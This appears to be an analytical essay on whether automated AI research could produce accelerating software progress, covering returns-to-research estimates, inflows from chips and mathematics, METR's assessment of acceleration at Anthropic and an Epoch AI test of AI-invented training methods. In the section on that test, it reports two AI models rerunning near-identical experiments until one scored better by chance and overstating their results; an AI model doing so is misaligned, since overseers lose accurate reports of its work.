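An average over the whole economy avoids this problem because it includes the fields that did badly. It also includes industries that AI companies depend on, such as construction and electricity. Epoch AI contrasts the economy-wide r of 0.32 with its figures for software. Taken at face value, 0.32 would rule out an explosion, but it is based on productivity as the measure of progress and comes from a period when every field was advancing. It therefore includes inflows from other fields that would fall behind if software sped up alone.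 It is more useful as a warning that a field with unusually high measured returns may have been lucky.

Epoch AI considers software and hardware together because both have risen at the same time and software may depend on hardware. It adds that explosive growth requires much stronger conditions if it comes from software alone than if it comes from both. Davidson and colleagues likewise sum the strength of all the feedback loops.

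But software and hardware may have improved together because investors put money into both at the same time, with neither learning much from the other. If so, s is small, and software's own record is a fair guide.

### Which other fields speed up

The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different scenario. The link between them is how fast the other fields improve relative to software. Let k be the growth rate of hardware divided by that of software. If k is constant, hardware rises in proportion to S^k, and software's effective difficulty exponent is

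β_S − k · φ_SH

If hardware stays constant, k is 0 and the full difficulty of software, β_S, applies. If hardware keeps pace, k is 1 and the whole inflow counts.

The next table applies this to four scenarios. In each one, AI does all the research in the fields named, and the automation in the rows above still applies. The subscript M stands for mathematics, so s_SM is the number of doublings of software that each doubling of mathematics eventually brings.

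| What AI automates | Exponent to use | What has to exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | β_S | r_S |
| Chip design too | β_S − k · φ_SH | r_S + (1 + s_SH) · r_H |
| Mathematics and other sciences too | Also subtract an inflow term for each science | Add s_SM · r_M, and a similar term for each other science |
| The whole economy | Also the economy's own β, about 3.1 | Add 1 for production and r_A/(1 − α) for economy-wide research |

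For software alone, r_S should exclude progress that comes from hardware. If experiments need computing power and its supply is not growing, r_S should include only the contribution of research labour.

Chip design counts twice because better chips can both run more AI researchers and open up new algorithms. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses a simpler rule that leaves out direct inflows and adds the returns of the fields involved. It starts from an r of about 5 for chip technology and lowers this to 3 because human thought makes up only about 60% of the inputs to chip research. It then doubles r to 6 because more computing also allows companies to train more capable AI. Finally, it lowers r to about 4 to account for the easy ideas already used, and somewhat further because chips are approaching physical limits. The doubling and the last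 two reductions are rough judgements, but r could be well below 4 and still exceed 1.

Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 75% for the two together. If the first two chances were independent, the chance that at least one loop would accelerate progress would be about 83%. Forethought's joint figure is lower because the same problem could weaken both loops. For example, if greater intelligence did little to help research, neither software nor chips would improve much faster.

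Mathematics helps software only through the ideas it supplies, because it doesn't provide the computing power that runs AI researchers. Suppose software's own r is 0.8 and s_SM is 0.5. If AI automates software research and mathematics but not chip design, progress accelerates when each doubling of AI labour brings more than 0.4 doublings of mathematics. This threshold is hard to apply because there is no obvious way to measure a doubling of mathematics.

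Automation also changes which fields belong to the feedback loop. Once AI does the research in a science that AI software draws ideas from, better software speeds up that science, and the resulting ideas improve the software further.

In a fully automated economy, growth can be explosive without r exceeding 1, and even the pessimistic figure of 0.32 is enough. Doubling the number of robots and chips doubles how many more they can produce, which contributes 1 to the total before any technology improves. Economy-wide research adds 0.53, bringing the total to 1.53 even without the terms for software and chips. Forethought makes the same argument about robots that build robots. To the objection that scarce natural resources would take more and more work to extract, it replies that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

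### How long outside discoveries take to arrive

These conditions describe the long run, after every field has had time to respond. A software acceleration could be over before then. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 3 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. The next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and in the equation all the doublings together take less than three months. If r is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

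New chips would arrive too late to affect either example much, because companies need years to design a chip, manufacture it and install it in data centres. Discoveries in mathematics or physics can take even longer to apply. During the months covered by the examples, software research would keep drawing on outside ideas at about the old rate, but software would improve so fast that those ideas would matter much less.

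The earlier example in which hardware improves at 0.3 a year shows the effect. With λ = 0.4, β = 0.7 and φ_SH = 1.4, the simple ratio from the record is 1.43. The table shows how this apparent r changes as software speeds up and hardware does not.

| Software growth per year | k | Effective difficulty | Apparent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
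| 10.0 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Returns estimated from a period of steady growth can therefore be well above 1 but fall below 1 soon after an acceleration begins. The faster software improves, the closer its returns come to those of a field advancing alone, which are 0.57 here.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time needed to complete one round of the feedback loop the generation time. The usual equations assume that better AI speeds up research immediately. If each round takes a fixed time, only a limited number of rounds can happen by any given date, so growth cannot become infinite however large the improvement in each round, though it can still be faster than exponential. Ord shows that growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

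This matters most when the loop includes hardware. If AI-designed chips took three years to come into use, the loop would run only about three times in a decade. Even if the joint returns were far above 1, progress through that loop would accelerate only over many years. In the software loop, the slowest step may be training a new system, which can take months. Forethought thinks developers could shorten it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, they could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better system.

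### Living off unused knowledge

Software researchers might not have to wait for new outside discoveries if they could use old ones that nobody had yet applied to AI. One likely example is Muon, a method for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how Muon came out of work on Newton–Schulz orthogonalization in October 2024. Newton–Schulz methods had by then been part of numerical mathematics for decades. Muon cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public speed contest by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

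The size of the unused stock depends on how long discoveries wait, on average, before anyone uses them. Suppose outside knowledge adds 0.3 a year to software growth. If the average wait is ten years, the stock holds ten years' worth of gains, or 3.0, which is enough to improve software about 20-fold. If the average wait is three years, the stock holds 0.9, enough for a 2.5-fold improvement.

AI researchers could quickly use up this stock of outside ideas. If they apply outside ideas m times as fast as before, and new ones keep arriving at the old rate, the stock will last for the average time an idea previously waited to be applied, divided by m − 1.

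| Average wait | Gain in the stock | Lasts, if used twice as fast | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.5-fold | 3 years | 4 months | 11 days |
| 10 years | 20-fold | 10 years | 13 months | 5 weeks |

Unused knowledge could therefore sustain a software acceleration for months, and perhaps long enough to matter a great deal. It could not replace a continuing inflow of new knowledge for long. While it lasted, it would make software's own returns look higher than they are.

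The table probably overstates what is available. Researchers would use the best ideas first, so later ones would bring smaller gains. Some ideas also need larger computers, and reading the literature faster would not make them usable sooner. The Transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grew with the amount of computing. The average delay before a discovery is used is also hard to estimate, because it can be measured only for discoveries that eventually proved useful.

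### Whether the source fields are speeding up

If AI also sped up the fields that supply software, it could refill the stock. Whether it does depends partly on how general its abilities are. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad from narrow improvement, in which AI systems get better at optimising measures of AI research but not at other valuable work. The joint figure would be the right one if improvement were broad, but narrow improvement would leave software to advance alone, so software's own returns would apply.

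AI that proves theorems speeds up mathematics, but a theorem speeds up AI research only if it leads to a better method. A proof that an existing training method works may explain the method without making it faster. New algorithms have a more direct effect. Ord mentions an AI system that in 2022 found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in training a neural network.

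*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a more recent case, from January 2026. An AI method called TTT-Discover improved a kernel used in the protein model AlphaFold. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. TTT-Discover's version was more than 15% better than the best human ones. The engineers who had set the task said it used a similar strategy to the best human attempts but executed it better. The article also mentions four recent improvements credited partly to AI systems, but the deep contributions it lists, such as Muon, came from people.

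These gains are in AI software or closely related work. They are evidence that AI is doing software research, but they provide little evidence about whether AI discoveries in mathematics have begun to influence training methods. Showing that would require tracing a training method back to a result that AI found in another field.

Chip design has had a feedback loop for much longer. Chan and colleagues note that better chips run better tools for designing chips. That loop has not been strong enough to stop chip research from getting harder. AI could strengthen the loop by doing more of the work. But chip research also includes developing manufacturing processes and equipment, which requires physical experiments that faster thinking cannot fully replace.

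### Faster research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on software itself is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

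METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they were before October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

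METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The company also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the headline estimate.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

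1. Progress comes from more training computing as well as better software. If software had supplied half of the old pace and computing grew no faster, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it had supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
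2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the required increase in labour keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. If they are right and software is improving two to three times as fast, the parallel-effort exponent (λ) for labour alone is between 0.28 and 0.44, ignoring the easy ideas used up along the way. That would be a useful measurement, but calculating r also requires knowing how quickly research gets harder over a longer period.

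The assessment also doesn't measure inflows. The measured pace would rise the same way whether Anthropic's AI systems invented a new training method, found one in an old statistics paper or copied one from a competitor. A single company is also a very narrow field. Several companies that would each slow down alone could keep one another going by copying improvements, just as two linked research fields can. To tell these possibilities apart, METR would need to know where the ideas behind each efficiency gain came from.

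### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a new discovery on its own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers gave two AI models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of AI chip time each and asked them to invent a method for improving an already trained model. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen SDPO or had internet access.

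Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their reports overstated the results.

Newer models whose training data probably covered SDPO also fell short of the human result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still obstacles.

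*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, however, found that AI agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own researchers graded the results.

Both tests cover only a few projects, and newer models may do better. The test results are consistent with METR's finding if AI mainly speeds up work that people still direct. A company can then get much more done per day without AI that can run a whole research project.

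Epoch AI's test doesn't directly measure inflows from other fields either, because SDPO comes from AI research itself. But its results for the newer models are relevant to the stock of unused knowledge, because those models had an idea available and could not make full use of it. If the same is true of ideas from other fields, which AI researchers would first have to recognise and adapt, the stock would run down more slowly and add less to the pace of progress.

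### How to judge a published estimate

Someone who comes across a new value of r for AI software can check it in five steps.

1. **Choose the scenario.** Decide which fields AI will speed up, since this determines which returns to add together.
2. **Check the unit.** A figure for running efficiency can be compared with 1 directly, while one for training efficiency first needs a value for η. Tadepalli also separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An estimate based on efficiency alone leaves out any feedback from growing capability.
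3. **List what else was growing.** This usually includes hardware, computing for experiments and research outside the group whose effort was counted.
4. **Correct for each of these.** Remove its contribution to past progress from r. If AI will speed it up too, add a separate term for it.
5. **Compare the times.** If the acceleration would be over before outside discoveries could arrive, use software's own returns and allow for a limited stock of unused ideas.

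Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish data on how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending divides between staff, data and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. This would help with several of these steps, but a record of which advances began in other fields would also be needed.

Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 illustrates the steps. It measures running efficiency, which is a suitable unit, and it counts research staff, whose numbers grew at 0.86 a year. If hardware improved at 0.3 a year over the same period, software's own r is 1.07 − 0.35 · s_SH. When only software research is automated, this r falls below 1 if s_SH exceeds 0.2, even before any deduction for experiments. At the upper end of the estimate's interval, 2.52, s_SH would have to exceed 4.4 for r to fall below 1.

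If AI takes over chip design as well and s_SH is 1, software's own r is 0.72 and the total is 0.72 + 2 · r_H. Progress then accelerates if r_H is above 0.14, and the published estimates for chips are many times higher. But the speed at which companies can manufacture and install the new chips could limit that acceleration.
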